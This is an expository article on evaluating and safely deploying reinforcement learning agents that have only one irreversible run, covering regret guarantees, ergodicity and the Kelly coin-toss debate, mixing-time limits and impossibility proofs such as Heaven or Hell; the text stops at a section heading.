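# Safe learning and evaluation when a learning agent gets only one run

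## What differs between many runs and one

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, observes what follows, receives a numerical score for the result, and changes how it acts. Researchers mostly study such programs in simulation, where they can restart a program as often as they like and average the results. Outside simulation, a program may get only one run. If it keeps learning during that run, where nobody can undo its actions, its owner can no longer rely on an average over many runs to know how this one will go.

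Engineers start a hypothetical controller for a factory's heating system from scratch 30 times in a simulator of the plant and look at the 30 results. They then install it once in the real plant, where it learns as it operates. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent et al., 2026) describes a real plant of this kind at a research factory, with two units that burn gas to make both heat and electricity, a boiler, and tanks that store hot water.

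The controller is the *agent*. The *environment* is everything it acts on or responds to: the boiler, the pipes, the workshop's demand for heat and the price of electricity. Every 180 seconds the agent reads the tank temperatures and other signals, which make up the *state*, and picks an *action*, such as lighting the boiler. It then receives a *reward*, here a negative number calculated from running costs and penalties for letting the water go cold. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, for every situation. A *run* is one complete sequence of observations, actions and rewards, and the *horizon*, T, is the number of steps that count towards performance. With one action every 180 seconds, a three-day horizon gives T = 1,440.

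The usual mathematical model for a learning agent is the *Markov decision process* (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of each next state, and a reward r(s, a). Its defining assumption is that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. This assumption fits real plants poorly. For example, Lademann and colleagues point out that three thermometers in a tank are not enough to determine how much heat it holds. In *Position*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) prefer a model in which the next observation can depend on the whole history so far. In that model no history repeats, so the agent never returns to exactly the same situation.

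A simulator gets around this with a *reset*, which returns the environment to its starting state so that another run can begin. The *ensemble* is the set of all runs that could have occurred from the same start, each with its probability. Each of the engineers' 30 runs is one draw from it, with its own *seed*, the number that fixes the simulator's random choices. Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021) report in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* that common test tasks reset every 100 to 1,000 steps, while it might be reasonable to arrange help for a real robot once every 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps. Resets can also refill a used-up resource, undo damage or rescue the agent from a bad position, and so they cut the link between a mistake and its consequences, as Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) observe in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*.

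*Regret* is the reward a reference policy would have earned minus what the agent earned. Sayedana, Caines and Mahajan (2024), in *Concentration of Cumulative Reward in Markov Decision Processes*, compare two versions of it. The first is T·J* − R_T(ω), where J* is the best achievable long-run average reward per step and R_T(ω) is the agent's total reward over T steps on the run ω. The second is R*_T(ω) − R_T(ω), where R*_T(ω) is the total reward the best policy would have earned under the same luck, such as the same cold snap and electricity prices. They prove that, with high probability, the two versions differ by at most about √T, up to logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that J* is the same from every starting state. This assumption fails if the environment contains a *trap*, a set of states that the agent cannot leave and where reward stays low.

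### Testing a policy and testing a learner

Engineers usually avoid this problem by freezing a reinforcement learning agent before they deploy it. Behdin and colleagues list as examples the Go program AlphaGo and the controllers for stratospheric balloons and fusion plasmas, all of which were trained at length first. The research factory's controller also learned beforehand, in a simulator.

A frozen policy is fairly easy to test, at least in principle, because it is the same policy in every trial. (In a real plant even this gets awkward. In 90 simulated days the factory's controller undercut the ordinary rule-based one, 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour against 8.8. Over three live days it cost slightly more, 8.6 against 8.3. The experimenters could fix the demand for heat but not the state in which each live trial began.)

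Sharma and colleagues score a frozen policy by its expected reward from a freshly drawn start. For an agent that must do its job while it learns, they use the average reward over its whole lifetime, with the start drawn exactly once. The heating controller's actions on Wednesday depend on what it learned from Tuesday's readings, which depended on what it tried on Monday. So the 43,200 steps of a 90-day simulation are one piece of evidence about how well it learns. A single long run could stand in for many only in an *ergodic* process, where the average along one long run equals the average across the ensemble of possible runs.

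In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) compare an algorithm to a subspecies of laboratory rat and an agent to a single rat. Thirty runs produce thirty agents with a spread of outcomes, and the mean may not resemble any of them. They ran DQN, a standard algorithm, on a toy task about driving an underpowered car out of a valley. The mean score was about −425, but the most likely score for any one agent was −450, and some agents scored −250. The mean is therefore of little use to someone who will have only one of these agents.

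The engineers can also spoil their 30 runs without noticing. If they watch complete simulated lifetimes and then pick the learning rate that did best, they use information that an agent with only one lifetime could not have. *Position* (2024), which argues against such lifetime tuning, proposes choosing these settings from the first few percent of a lifetime and keeping them for the rest.

Learning during operation lets an agent adapt as the plant changes, for example when boilers wear, tariffs move or someone adds a machine. *GVFs in the Real World* (Janjua, Shah and colleagues, 2023) compared two predictors of sensor readings at a real drinking-water plant for which no good simulator existed. The predictor that kept updating did significantly better than the one trained only on old logs, but it only made predictions and did not control the plant. An agent that acts must also deal with the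 consequences of its actions. *You Only Live Once* (2022) studies a version of this problem called single-life reinforcement learning, in which an agent with some earlier data must finish one task in an altered setting within one episode and recover from its own mistakes.

### Four kinds of guarantee

Theorems about learning agents come in four forms, and some are much more useful than others to someone with one run. R(T) denotes regret at horizon T.

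The theorem bounds R(T) **in expectation**, meaning on average over the ensemble of runs: E[R(T)] ≤ F(T). Any single run can exceed F(T) by a wide margin as long as the average stays within it.

A **high-probability bound** guarantees that P(R(T) > F(T, δ)) ≤ δ. With δ = 0.05, a single run has at least a 95% chance of staying within the bound, but there is no limit on how large its regret can be if it doesn't. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) proves that an algorithm can satisfy such a bound at every horizon at once and still have expected regret that grows in proportion to T, as it would for an algorithm that never learned.

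Regret is a sum, so in a medical setting it does not distinguish a few severe complications from many mild side effects. A PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee instead limits the number of mistakes. With probability 1 − δ, the number of episodes in which the agent's policy falls short of the best by more than ε stays below a fixed figure. An algorithm tuned for one ε can behave arbitrarily at other levels, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, so Dann and colleagues propose a uniform version that covers every ε at once. But all of these measures are taken over episodes that each begin with a reset, and a PAC guarantee can hold even if one of those episodes is fatal.

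In *Minimal-Exploration Allocation Policies*, Cowan and Katehakis (2015) observe that an experimenter may care more about the path she is on than about the average over all paths. They study *bandits*, problems in which the agent repeatedly chooses among a few options with unknown average payoffs and no choice affects later ones. For any function g that grows without limit, however slowly, and meets mild conditions, they construct a policy whose regret grows only as fast as g, with probability one. The policy tries every option at least g(t) times by step t and otherwise takes the option that looks best so far. The bound holds on each run after some finite step, but the theorem puts no ceiling on when that step comes, so it gives no bound for a horizon of 1,440 steps. Cowan and Katehakis mostly advise against using these policies, because the good behaviour may arrive only on impractically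 long timescales.

**For every possible sequence.** This form of guarantee assumes no probabilities for the data. Orabona's *Online Learning* (2019) sets out the underlying theory, in which data arrive one item at a time from a source that may be random, drifting or hostile. *The Bayesian Stability Zoo* (2023) restates a standard theorem about a learner that follows the advice of m experts and scores 0 or 1 in each of T rounds. Some strategy keeps the learner's regret against the best expert below √(2T log m), whatever sequence an adversary picks. With ten experts and 1,440 rounds, this bound is about 81 rounds.

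Low regret under this theorem does not guarantee that a single run avoids disaster, because the theorem scores the best expert on the situations that actually came up. If the heating controller cracks the boiler in its first hour, the best expert is also scored with a cracked boiler, and regret stays small. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) makes this criticism of much of learning theory. In its definition of regret, the agent and the reference policy start from the same state and then follow separate courses, so the cracked boiler counts against the agent.

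### When an average binds a single run

An expectation looks like the weakest of these guarantees for one run, yet in one case it binds. Suppose a loss L is never negative and its average over the ensemble is at most r. Then for any c > 0,

P(L ≥ c) ≤ r/c.

This is Markov's inequality, and the proof is short. The runs on which L reaches c contribute at least c · P(L ≥ c) to the average, and no other run contributes less than zero, so c · P(L ≥ c) ≤ r. Now let L be the number of *catastrophes* in one deployment, meaning errors whose damage no later good performance can make up for. If the expected number is 0.01, set c = 1, and the chance of any catastrophe is at most 1%. The steps may depend on one another in any way and the agent may learn however it likes. (Where anyone would get the 0.01 from is another matter.)

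A high average reward gives no such assurance, because good runs can offset bad ones. Suppose one controller saves a million euros in nine runs out of ten and causes two million euros of damage in the tenth. Its average gain is 700,000 euros. Another controller that saves 500,000 euros every time has a lower average but never wrecks anything. If reward has a maximum, however, an average close to it does limit the chance of a large shortfall, because the shortfall from the maximum is a loss that can't be negative. That helps only if the reward function's penalty for wrecking a plant roughly matches the actual damage.

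Markov's inequality is often very loose, but Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, found a setting where it is nearly exact. The best bandit algorithms have expected regret that grows like log T, so by Markov's inequality the chance that regret exceeds a fixed fraction of T is at most of order (log T)/T. Fan and Glynn prove that for algorithms tuned to minimise expected regret, the true chance is roughly 1/T, which makes disastrous runs about as common as this bound allows. In these runs, the best option usually gives low rewards the first few times by chance, so the agent underestimates it and rarely tries it again. More exploration makes such runs rarer but raises average regret. That tradeoff is reasonable in a bandit problem, but in a boiler room the exploration itself may cause the damage.

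### One run or a fleet

A learning agent on physical hardware can still get many runs. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 100 training runs on three kinds of real robot. Some commercial systems get far more repetition. Behdin and colleagues describe Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers, handles over 400 million requests a day, and updates its policy from users' reactions every one and a half to two hours. A bad suggestion wastes a moment of one programmer's time, and the next request starts more or less afresh.

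These are repeated trials, but they share a policy, so one bad update affects everyone, and the shared learner in effect has one long run. This correlation between trials quickly reduces the evidence they provide. If every pair of n trials has correlation ρ, their average is only as precise as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent trials. With ρ = 0.01, a million sessions are worth about 100 independent ones, and adding more cannot raise that number above 100. Trials can also affect one another. In Behdin and colleagues' other example, the ride-hailing company Lyft uses a learning algorithm to match drivers to riders, and each match moves a driver, which changes the matches available next.

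Expected catastrophes add up across a fleet whether or not the failures are correlated, so if each of a hundred factories has a 0.01 probability of catastrophe, the expected total is one. Unlike the operator of a single heating plant, the operator of a fleet can learn from that catastrophe and fix the other ninety-nine factories, provided the loss is bearable and the failure does not strike all of them at once.

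Its owner therefore needs to find out three things: whether the agent can learn in the plant without doing irreparable damage, whether tests beforehand could show that it will, and whether the live controller's behaviour can give warning while someone still has time to step in. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes a 35-day trial in which an AI controller, trained on a simulator, ran a distillation column at a Japanese chemical plant. The operators called a colleague several times to ask whether they could switch it off, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The trial went well, but the operators could not have known that it would when they called.

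## What one run reveals about the others

Suppose the engineers freeze their heating controller, run it in the real plant for a year and average its reward. They would like to use that average to forecast the reward for next year, or for an identical plant across town. They might also use the average of 30 simulated runs to forecast the single live run. Both forecasts rely on the reward being ergodic, which it often isn't.

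Ergodicity concerns whether two averages agree. The *ensemble average* at step t is E[r_t], the mean reward across the ensemble. The *time average* of a single run is the limit of (r_1 + … + r_T)/T as T grows. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, define a reward process as ergodic if, with probability one, the time average of a run equals the ensemble average at every step. This condition is demanding because the ensemble average must be the same at every step, which rules out a plant that starts with cold tanks. The paper therefore adds a weaker version, *asymptotic ergodicity*, which compares the time average only with the ensemble average at late steps.

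### The coin toss

The standard example of a non-ergodic process comes from the physicists Ole Peters and Murray Gell-Mann, in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014). A player starts with 100 and stakes all of it on a fair coin, over and over. Heads adds 50% and tails takes away 40%. The expected factor per round is ½ · 1.5 + ½ · 0.6 = 1.05, and the rounds are independent, so expected wealth after n rounds is

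E[W_n] = 100 · 1.05ⁿ.

The typical player does much worse. About half the tosses in a long run are heads, and one head and one tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 · 0.6 = 0.9, in either order. That is a factor of √0.9 ≈ 0.949 per round, a loss of about 5%. After 100 rounds, mean wealth is about 13,150 and median wealth is about 0.5.

After two rounds the four equally likely results are 225, 90, 90 and 36, so the mean is 110.25, but three players in four have already lost money. After 100 rounds a player needs at least 56 heads to be ahead, which happens in about 14% of runs. After 1,000 rounds only about one run in 7,000 is ahead. More than half of the 100-round mean of 13,150 comes from runs with 71 or more heads, which occur about once in 62,000 tries. An engineer who simulated the 100-round game 1,000 times would probably see no such run and would report an average far below the true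 one.

Each toss adds either log 1.5 or log 0.6 to the logarithm of the player's wealth, however rich the player is, so the law of large numbers applies. On almost every run, the average change in log wealth per round approaches ½ log 0.9 ≈ −0.053, which is also its ensemble average. Changes in log wealth are therefore ergodic, unlike changes in wealth.

### Training an agent to play

Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, gave this game to a learning algorithm. They let the agent choose what fraction F of its wealth to stake in each round. Expected wealth is then 100(1 + 0.05F)ⁿ, which is largest at F = 1. The growth rate along a single long run is

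½ log(1 + 0.5F) + ½ log(1 − 0.4F),

which is largest at F = 0.25, where wealth grows by about 0.6% a round. Gamblers know this rule as the Kelly criterion.

The experimenters trained PPO (proximal policy optimisation), one of the most widely used reinforcement learning algorithms, with its usual settings for 100,000 episodes. They then ran the resulting policy 100 times for 1,000 rounds each. The median final wealth was 0.00025 and the mean was 115. When they trained PPO again with the change in log wealth as the reward, the median was 5,645 and the mean was 15,883.

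It is odd that the first agent lost on the mean as well, since the mean was what it had learned to maximise. When the experimenters ran its policy a million times instead of a hundred, the mean came out at about 48,010, three times that of the more careful agent. During its 100,000 training episodes PPO had met a few enormous wins and had learned to value the risks that led to them. A hundred test runs were too few to contain another such win. (This is a problem for anyone who puts confidence intervals on an average over seeds.)

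A player who always stakes 25% has a median of about 49,800 after 1,000 rounds, nearly nine times the second agent's. In some training attempts, the agent also got stuck on staking nothing, which at least avoids losses.

In most environments nobody knows the right transformation in advance, so Baumann and colleagues estimate one from data. They measure how strongly rewards fluctuate at each level of accumulated return, fit a smooth curve v(u) to these fluctuations, and use the function h(x) = ∫ du/√v(u), which makes the fluctuations roughly equal in size at every level. In the coin toss the variance is proportional to the square of wealth, so 1/√v(u) is proportional to 1/u and h is the logarithm. The method needs a recorded run. Baumann and colleagues correctly note in their 2026 tutorial that one run at full stake is enough for the coin toss, but a player who made that run with real money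 would have almost nothing left to bet.

Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, skip the transformation and change the objective to

(1 − λ) · (expected discounted reward) + λ · (growth rate along a run),

with λ between 0 and 1. For wealth that grows by multiplication, the geometric mean estimates the growth rate correctly. Real rewards can be negative, which rules out taking roots, so they add up the rewards in a window of N steps, take the N-th root of the sum's absolute value, and put the sign back. With λ = 1 the agent learns a winning strategy in the coin toss. But their theory assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it does not cover an agent that can break something for good.

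Another remedy keeps the reward unchanged but has the agent face the same choice many times within one training episode, carrying its wealth forward, so that losses compound before it updates its policy. Averaging reward over time, as a long-established branch of reinforcement learning does, would not help here. Baumann and colleagues point out that these methods still take an expectation first, and the expectation favours staking everything.

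All of these remedies have worked on simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart or landing a simulated spacecraft. The coin-toss agents learned caution by going broke thousands of times in simulation, but an agent in its only run would need to be cautious from the start.

### The economists' objection

Peters draws a much larger conclusion from the coin toss. He and Alexander Adamou argue in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) that in a non-ergodic setting an expected value is unrelated to what any one person experiences over time. They propose that people maximise the long-run growth rate of their wealth instead. Peters and Gell-Mann write that their concepts resolve the fundamental problem of decision theory.

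Several economists replied that Peters had misunderstood *expected utility theory*. In this theory, a person assigns a utility u(W) to each possible outcome W and picks the gamble with the highest E[u(W)]. The utility need not be proportional to money. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, point out that the theory covers a single decision by one person, where there is nothing to average over time or across people. It therefore makes no assumption about ergodicity, while the growth-rate rule needs one.

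They also give an example in which the growth-rate rule goes badly wrong. Someone has $10,000 and must choose between two processes, each lasting three rounds. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 every round. Process B multiplies it by 10 with probability 0.9999 and otherwise by 10^(−200,000). More than 99.9% of the time, B leaves them with $10 million, while A always leaves them with less than a cent. But the expected change in the base-10 logarithm of wealth is −3 per round for A and about −19 for B, so someone following the growth-rate rule would choose A.

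Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, compares the two approaches on a standard investment problem. An investor divides money between a safe asset with return r and a risky one with expected return μ and volatility σ. Maximising growth puts the share (μ − r)/σ² into the risky asset. Expected utility theory, with a common family of utility functions, gives (μ − r)/(γσ²), where γ measures the investor's aversion to risk. The two agree only when γ = 1, which is logarithmic utility. (Toda's main complaint, as the title suggests, is that Peters's programme has made few testable predictions.)

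The same family of utilities applies to the coin toss. A player with γ = 2 stakes about 12.5% of their wealth each round, and one with γ = 1 stakes the Kelly fraction of 25%. A player with γ = ½ stakes 50%, and their median wealth stays at 100. Nothing about ergodicity shows that this last player is making a mistake.

The economist Paul Samuelson made this point decades before Peters, in a 1971 paper titled *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing* (Samuelson, 2011). He grants that the growth-maximising strategy is virtually certain to end up ahead in a long enough sequence, but shows that it still isn't the best strategy for someone with a different utility function, however long the sequence. Such a person may choose another strategy because of the few runs in which the growth-maximising one does badly or a rival does spectacularly well.

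Those bad runs can wipe out nearly all of a player's wealth. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, defends growth-maximising (Kelly) betting but accepts Samuelson's theoretical points. Ziemba reports a simulation of 700 bets, each with a 14% edge, repeated 1,000 times from a starting wealth of 1,000. The median player who followed the Kelly rule finished with 17,269, and the unluckiest finished with 18. Staking half as much raised the worst result to 145 but cut the median to 8,043.

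Ford and Kay (2023) continued the dispute in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, arguing that Peters's programme is traditional growth maximisation with a new justification. Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues, including Peters, answer in their *Reply* (2023) that Ford and Kay have misread the theory, and cite laboratory experiments in its favour. In one of these, described in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2021), Meder, Rabe and colleagues found that people chose as if they had logarithmic utility when gambles multiplied their wealth and linear utility when gambles added to it. Doctor and colleagues, who had seen an earlier version of the paper, objected that the experimenters paid people only a final sum, based on 10 of 312 rounds, but analysed each choice as if its outcome had been paid immediately.

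For the owner of a single learning agent, the economists have the stronger theoretical argument, because the growth-rate rule describes a run that never ends and the owner's will. The coin toss is a good reason not to maximise average money, but an engineer who replaces wealth with its logarithm in the reward has chosen a utility function, whatever the justification. Peters's warning about averages still applies to simulation results.

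### The delivery robot

Baumann and colleagues give a second example that looks similar but goes wrong for a different reason. A delivery robot earns 100 points for each delivery and loses one point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps and earns 90 points, but it crosses a busy area, and on average one trip in 100 ends with a passer-by wrecking the robot for good. The safe route takes 20 steps and earns 80 points. The direct route has the higher average, about 89 points per trip, but a robot that takes it many times will almost surely be destroyed.

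Here the expected value gives the right answer once it covers enough trips. The robot survives its first k trips on the direct route with probability 0.99ᵏ, so its expected total over n trips is

90 · (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99ⁿ) = 8,910 · (1 − 0.99ⁿ).

This can never exceed 8,910, while the safe route earns 80n. After 22 trips the direct route is still ahead, by about 1,767 to 1,760. The safe route overtakes it on the 23rd trip and earns 80,000 over 1,000 trips. (If both robots have the same number of time steps rather than trips, the direct route allows twice as many deliveries, and the safe route needs about 1,900 steps to catch up.) The mistake was to judge a long deployment by a single trip. In the coin toss, however, a longer horizon makes the problem worse by widening the gap between the mean and the median. After 1,000 rounds the mean is about 10²³ and the median about 10⁻²¹.

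Engineers can shorten the horizon without meaning to, because most reinforcement learning algorithms *discount* later rewards, counting each a little less than the one before. If each trip counts for 0.9 of the previous one, the direct route is worth about 817 points and the safe route 800, so the agent would take the direct route for as long as it lasted. If each trip counted for more than about 0.92 of the previous one, the agent would prefer the safe route.

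A correct horizon doesn't solve every problem either. If the job really lasts only 20 trips, the direct route has the higher expected total, 1,622 points against 1,600. But the reward function doesn't include the price of the robot, and the owner accepts an 18% chance of losing it for those 22 extra points.

### When one run is enough

Baumann and colleagues give a condition under which we can learn from a single long run what the others would do. They assume a fixed policy, a finite number of states, and transition probabilities that never change. A *recurrent class* is a set of states that the process never leaves once it has entered, and within which it keeps returning to every state. If there is only one such class, and the process does not move through it in a rigid cycle, then the reward is asymptotically ergodic. Wherever a run starts, it ends up in the same class and visits the states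 there in the same long-run proportions, so every run has the same time average of reward.

This fails with two recurrent classes. Suppose a delivery robot might be deployed in a small town or a big city, and can't travel between them. The robot would learn little about the dangers of the city from a year in the town. A policy that maximises the average over both places may also be wrong for each.

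An agent can meet the condition and still be unsafe. The robot that always uses the direct route has two states, working and destroyed, and "destroyed" is its only recurrent class. The theorem therefore applies, and both the time average and the late ensemble average are zero. One long run correctly shows how all the others will end, but the robot is destroyed in the process. Baumann and colleagues list such irreversible states among the causes of non-ergodicity. This is right under their stricter definition, because the expected reward on the first trip is 89 and the time average is zero, but under their weaker definition the robot counts as ergodic.

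The theorem also requires a fixed policy, but a learning agent's policy changes. Treating the agent's memory as part of the state would keep the rule for updating the policy fixed, but an agent that keeps accumulating experience never returns to an earlier memory, so it has no finite set of states to keep revisiting.

*Pólya's urn*, a classic model from probability theory, shows what can happen in such a process. An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this forever. With probability one, the share of red balls converges to a limit. If 800 of the first 1,000 balls are red, the eventual share will almost certainly lie between 76% and 84%, so someone who has watched this urn can forecast its future fairly well. But the limit for a second urn that starts the same way is uniformly distributed between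 0% and 100%, so a final share of 5% red is as likely as one of 50% or 80%.

Watching the first urn for longer would not expose the problem. Its draws have exactly the same distribution as tosses of a coin whose bias someone picked uniformly at random between 0 and 1 before the first toss. If the urn settles at 80% red, its sequence therefore looks just like one from a coin that lands red 80% of the time. That coin would give 80% again on every other run and the urn would not, but no statistical test on a single sequence can tell them apart.

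A learning agent can behave like the urn if early luck reinforces itself, as it does in the disastrous bandit runs that Fan and Glynn found. The reward on such a run may still be steady. If one heating controller has settled into a cheap and reliable routine by spring, its owner has learned something about that controller, but little about how a new copy of the same algorithm would perform in another plant.

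### How much a long run is worth

Even when an infinitely long run would be enough, a finite run contains less information than its length suggests. Two temperature readings taken 180 seconds apart are almost the same, so the second adds little. The *mixing time* measures how long a process's starting state keeps affecting where the process is likely to be. *Mixing Time Estimation in Reversible Markov Chains from a Single Sample Path* (Hsu, Kontorovich and colleagues, 2017) defines it as the number of steps after which, from any starting state, the probability of finding the process in any given set of states is within ¼ of its long-run value.

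As a rule of thumb, N dependent steps are worth about N/τ independent ones, where τ is the mixing time. If we cut the run into blocks of length τ and keep one reading from each, the N/τ readings we keep are nearly independent, and the ones in between mostly repeat the same information. For a simple process in which the correlation between readings k steps apart is ρᵏ, the exact factor to divide N by when estimating an average is (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.99 this is 199, so 10,000 steps are worth about 50 independent readings.

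Suppose the heating plant's state has little effect on its state half a day, or 240 steps, later. A three-day trial of a frozen controller, with its 1,440 steps, is then worth about six independent observations, and 90 days are worth 180. Half a day is probably optimistic, since demand for heat also depends on the season. In some processes, the effect of earlier states never fades. Shekhtman, Zhou and colleagues (2025) give human dialogue, the rhythm of walking and data from wearable sensors as examples in *Nearly Instance-Optimal Parameter Recovery from Many Trajectories via Hellinger Localization*.

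An engineer needs to know τ to apply the rule, but may have only the run itself to estimate it from. Hsu and colleagues prove that this estimation can fail even for a process with only two states. The *spectral gap*, a number between 0 and 1, determines how fast the process mixes. Let π be the long-run frequency of the rarer state. For any estimation method and any path length up to 1/(4π) steps, there is a two-state process for which the method's estimate of the gap is off by at least 1/8 with probability at least 3/8. This happens because the expected number of visits to the rare state in 1/(4π) steps is about 1/4, so most paths never reach it and contain no information about how long the process would stay there.

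If the plant enters some unusual condition on one step in 100,000, or about once in 208 days, then 1/(4π) is 25,000 steps, or 52 days. Until then, the engineers cannot count on the data to show how quickly the plant would recover from that condition. The requirement grows with the number of states, and in the worst case an accurate estimate requires a path long enough to visit every state many times.

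Hsu and colleagues construct a confidence interval for the mixing time from a single path, without knowing anything else about the process, and its width shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the path's length. They assume that the process is ergodic, has finitely many states, and is *reversible*, meaning that it would look statistically the same if a recording were played backwards. A plant that burns gas is not reversible. Because the method assumes ergodicity, a narrow interval is also no evidence that the plant has only one recurrent class. They note that the problem becomes much easier with a device that can restart the process from any chosen state.

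### One long run or many short ones

Engineers often use data from a run to fit a model, for example to predict a plant's output from its sensor readings. In *Learning from many trajectories*, Tu, Frostig and Soltanolkotabi (2022) work out how the model's error depends on how the data are divided into runs. A learner receives m independent runs of T steps each. At every step it sees n numbers and an output, which is a linear function of those numbers plus noise, and it has to recover the function. Its error is the average squared error of its predictions over a new run, excluding the noise.

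If there are at least about as many runs (m) as input numbers (n), the worst-case error is of order n/(mT), where T is the number of steps per run. This is the same rate as for mT independent examples, however strongly the steps within a run depend on one another. With fewer runs, the worst-case error is at least of order n²/(m²T). For example, with n = 20 and a single run of 10,000 steps, this bound is 400/10,000 = 0.04, ignoring constants. With 10,000 independent draws, the error would be 20/10,000 = 0.002, so the dependence between steps makes it 20 times larger.

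The formula for many runs also gives 0.002 for 20 runs of 500 steps. Tu and colleagues warn against comparing this with the 0.04 for the single run, so the lower figure does not show that the engineers should have made 20 shorter runs instead. Both rates assume that the fresh run used for testing is as long as the training runs, so the 0.04 is an average over 10,000 steps of prediction and the 0.002 is an average over 500. The longer test is harder because, in the systems that produce the worst case, the state drifts further and further from its starting point, and a small error in the fitted function then causes larger and larger errors in prediction.

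Their theorems for linear systems also cover tests of other lengths, so the single long run and the 20 short ones can be compared fairly. Both come out at 0.002 on a test of 500 steps and at 0.04 on a test of 10,000 steps. To isolate the harm done by dependence, Tu and colleagues use a different comparison, in which they imagine drawing the reading for each step separately from its distribution at that step, which nobody could do in practice, and test over the same length. In this sense, the contrast between 0.04 and 0.002 for the single run is fair.

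So at equal test lengths, resets do not reduce the error for these linear systems. Their advantage is that they also work for many other systems. Tu and colleagues give the example of a process that draws n random numbers at the first step and then repeats them forever. However long the run, it contains only one distinct example, and the learner needs n. Twenty restarts would supply 20. As in Pólya's urn, chance decides something early and the rest of the run repeats it.

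For processes that do mix, the N/τ rule can be too pessimistic. In this kind of regression, a single run reaches the same error rate as independent data once its length passes a *burn-in* of about n times the mixing time. Before that point, no method can guarantee anything useful for some processes. With 20 inputs and a mixing time of half a day, the burn-in is about 4,800 steps, or ten days, again ignoring constants. Shekhtman and colleagues extend the result for many runs to a much wider range of models and show that, under suitable conditions, all mT steps count. Their method still needs independent runs, which the owner of one live plant doesn't have.

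### If nothing limits the dependence

All of these rates assume something about how strongly the present depends on the past, such as a bound on the mixing time or a linear system. A weaker assumption is that the process is *stationary*, meaning its statistics do not change over time, and *ergodic*, meaning its time averages converge to the expected values. But this convergence can take arbitrarily long. For example, a process might alternate between two conditions and stay in each for a random time that averages a million steps. It is ergodic, and it is stationary if it starts from its long-run distribution, but most runs of 10,000 steps show only one of the two conditions. For any run length, some process of this kind switches so rarely that averages from a single run will usually be misleading.

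For some questions, even an infinitely long run is not enough. Adams and Nobel (1998), in *On Density Estimation from Ergodic Processes*, proved that no procedure can estimate the *density* of every stationary ergodic process that has one, even in the limit. The density is the curve that shows how a process's values are distributed over the long run. The share of time a boiler spends above 90 degrees does converge, as does the share for any other threshold fixed in advance. But estimating a density requires finer and finer intervals as the data accumulate, and strong dependence can keep the estimates wrong at every scale. Adams and Nobel proved a similar result for the *support*, the range of values the process can take, which matters to an engineer worried about extreme temperatures.

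*Discrimination between B-processes Is Impossible* (Ryabko, 2010) shows that no procedure can reliably tell whether two independent sequences of zeros and ones came from the same kind of process, even when both come from B-processes, a large and relatively well-behaved class of stationary ergodic processes. For any procedure, there are B-processes on which it keeps making mistakes with non-negligible frequency, however long the sequences become. An engineer with one log from a simulator and one from the plant therefore has no general-purpose test of whether the two behave alike. A test can work only if the engineer already knows, from the physics of the plant or from other plants like it, something that limits how far back earlier values affect later ones.

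## Proofs that trial and error cannot be made safe on its own

An agent that acts in a plant needs prior knowledge just as much as an engineer who studies the plant's logs does. A proof of only a few lines shows that without prior knowledge, no learning algorithm can guarantee good results in a single run, however much computing power it uses.

### Heaven or Hell

Plaut and colleagues call the example behind this proof the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two actions, and its first choice is final. In world A, action 1 gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and action 2 always gives 0. In world B, the rewards are swapped. The agent knows all of this except which world it is in.

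Whatever algorithm the agent uses, it picks action 1 with some probability q. It has not yet observed anything that could differ between the worlds, so q is the same in both. The best policy earns T over T steps in either world, so the agent's expected regret is

(1 − q)T in world A and qT in world B.

The two expected regrets add up to T, so at least one of them is T/2 or more. Tossing a fair coin gives an expected regret of exactly T/2 in both worlds, and no algorithm has a better worst case. On any single run, the regret is either 0 or T.

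After one step the agent knows for certain which world it is in, but it can no longer use that knowledge. With resets the problem is trivial, because an agent that finds itself in Hell can pick the other action in every later episode and lose only one episode's reward in total.

A cautious agent cannot avoid the problem by leaving unknown actions alone. Suppose it has a safe action that always earns ½ per step, and one untried button that leads either to Heaven, where it earns 1 per step forever, or to Hell, where it earns 0 forever. Let w be the number of steps it waits before pressing the button, with w = T if it never does so in T steps. Its regret is w/2 if the button leads to Heaven and (T − w)/2 if it leads to Hell. The agent sees the same things in both worlds until it presses, so w has the same distribution in both. The two expected regrets therefore add up to T/2, and the larger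 one is at least T/4.

The proof rules out a guarantee that an agent will both be safe and earn nearly as much reward as possible. An agent that already knows a safe action, such as not pressing the button, can still be safe by always taking it.

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* makes the same point in terms of classes of environments. A class is *learnable* if some family of policies does almost as well as possible in every environment in the class, once the agent cares enough about the distant future. Bandit problems are always learnable, because no choice affects later ones. Even a class containing only the two worlds of Heaven or Hell is not learnable.

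### Assuming that the agent can always get back

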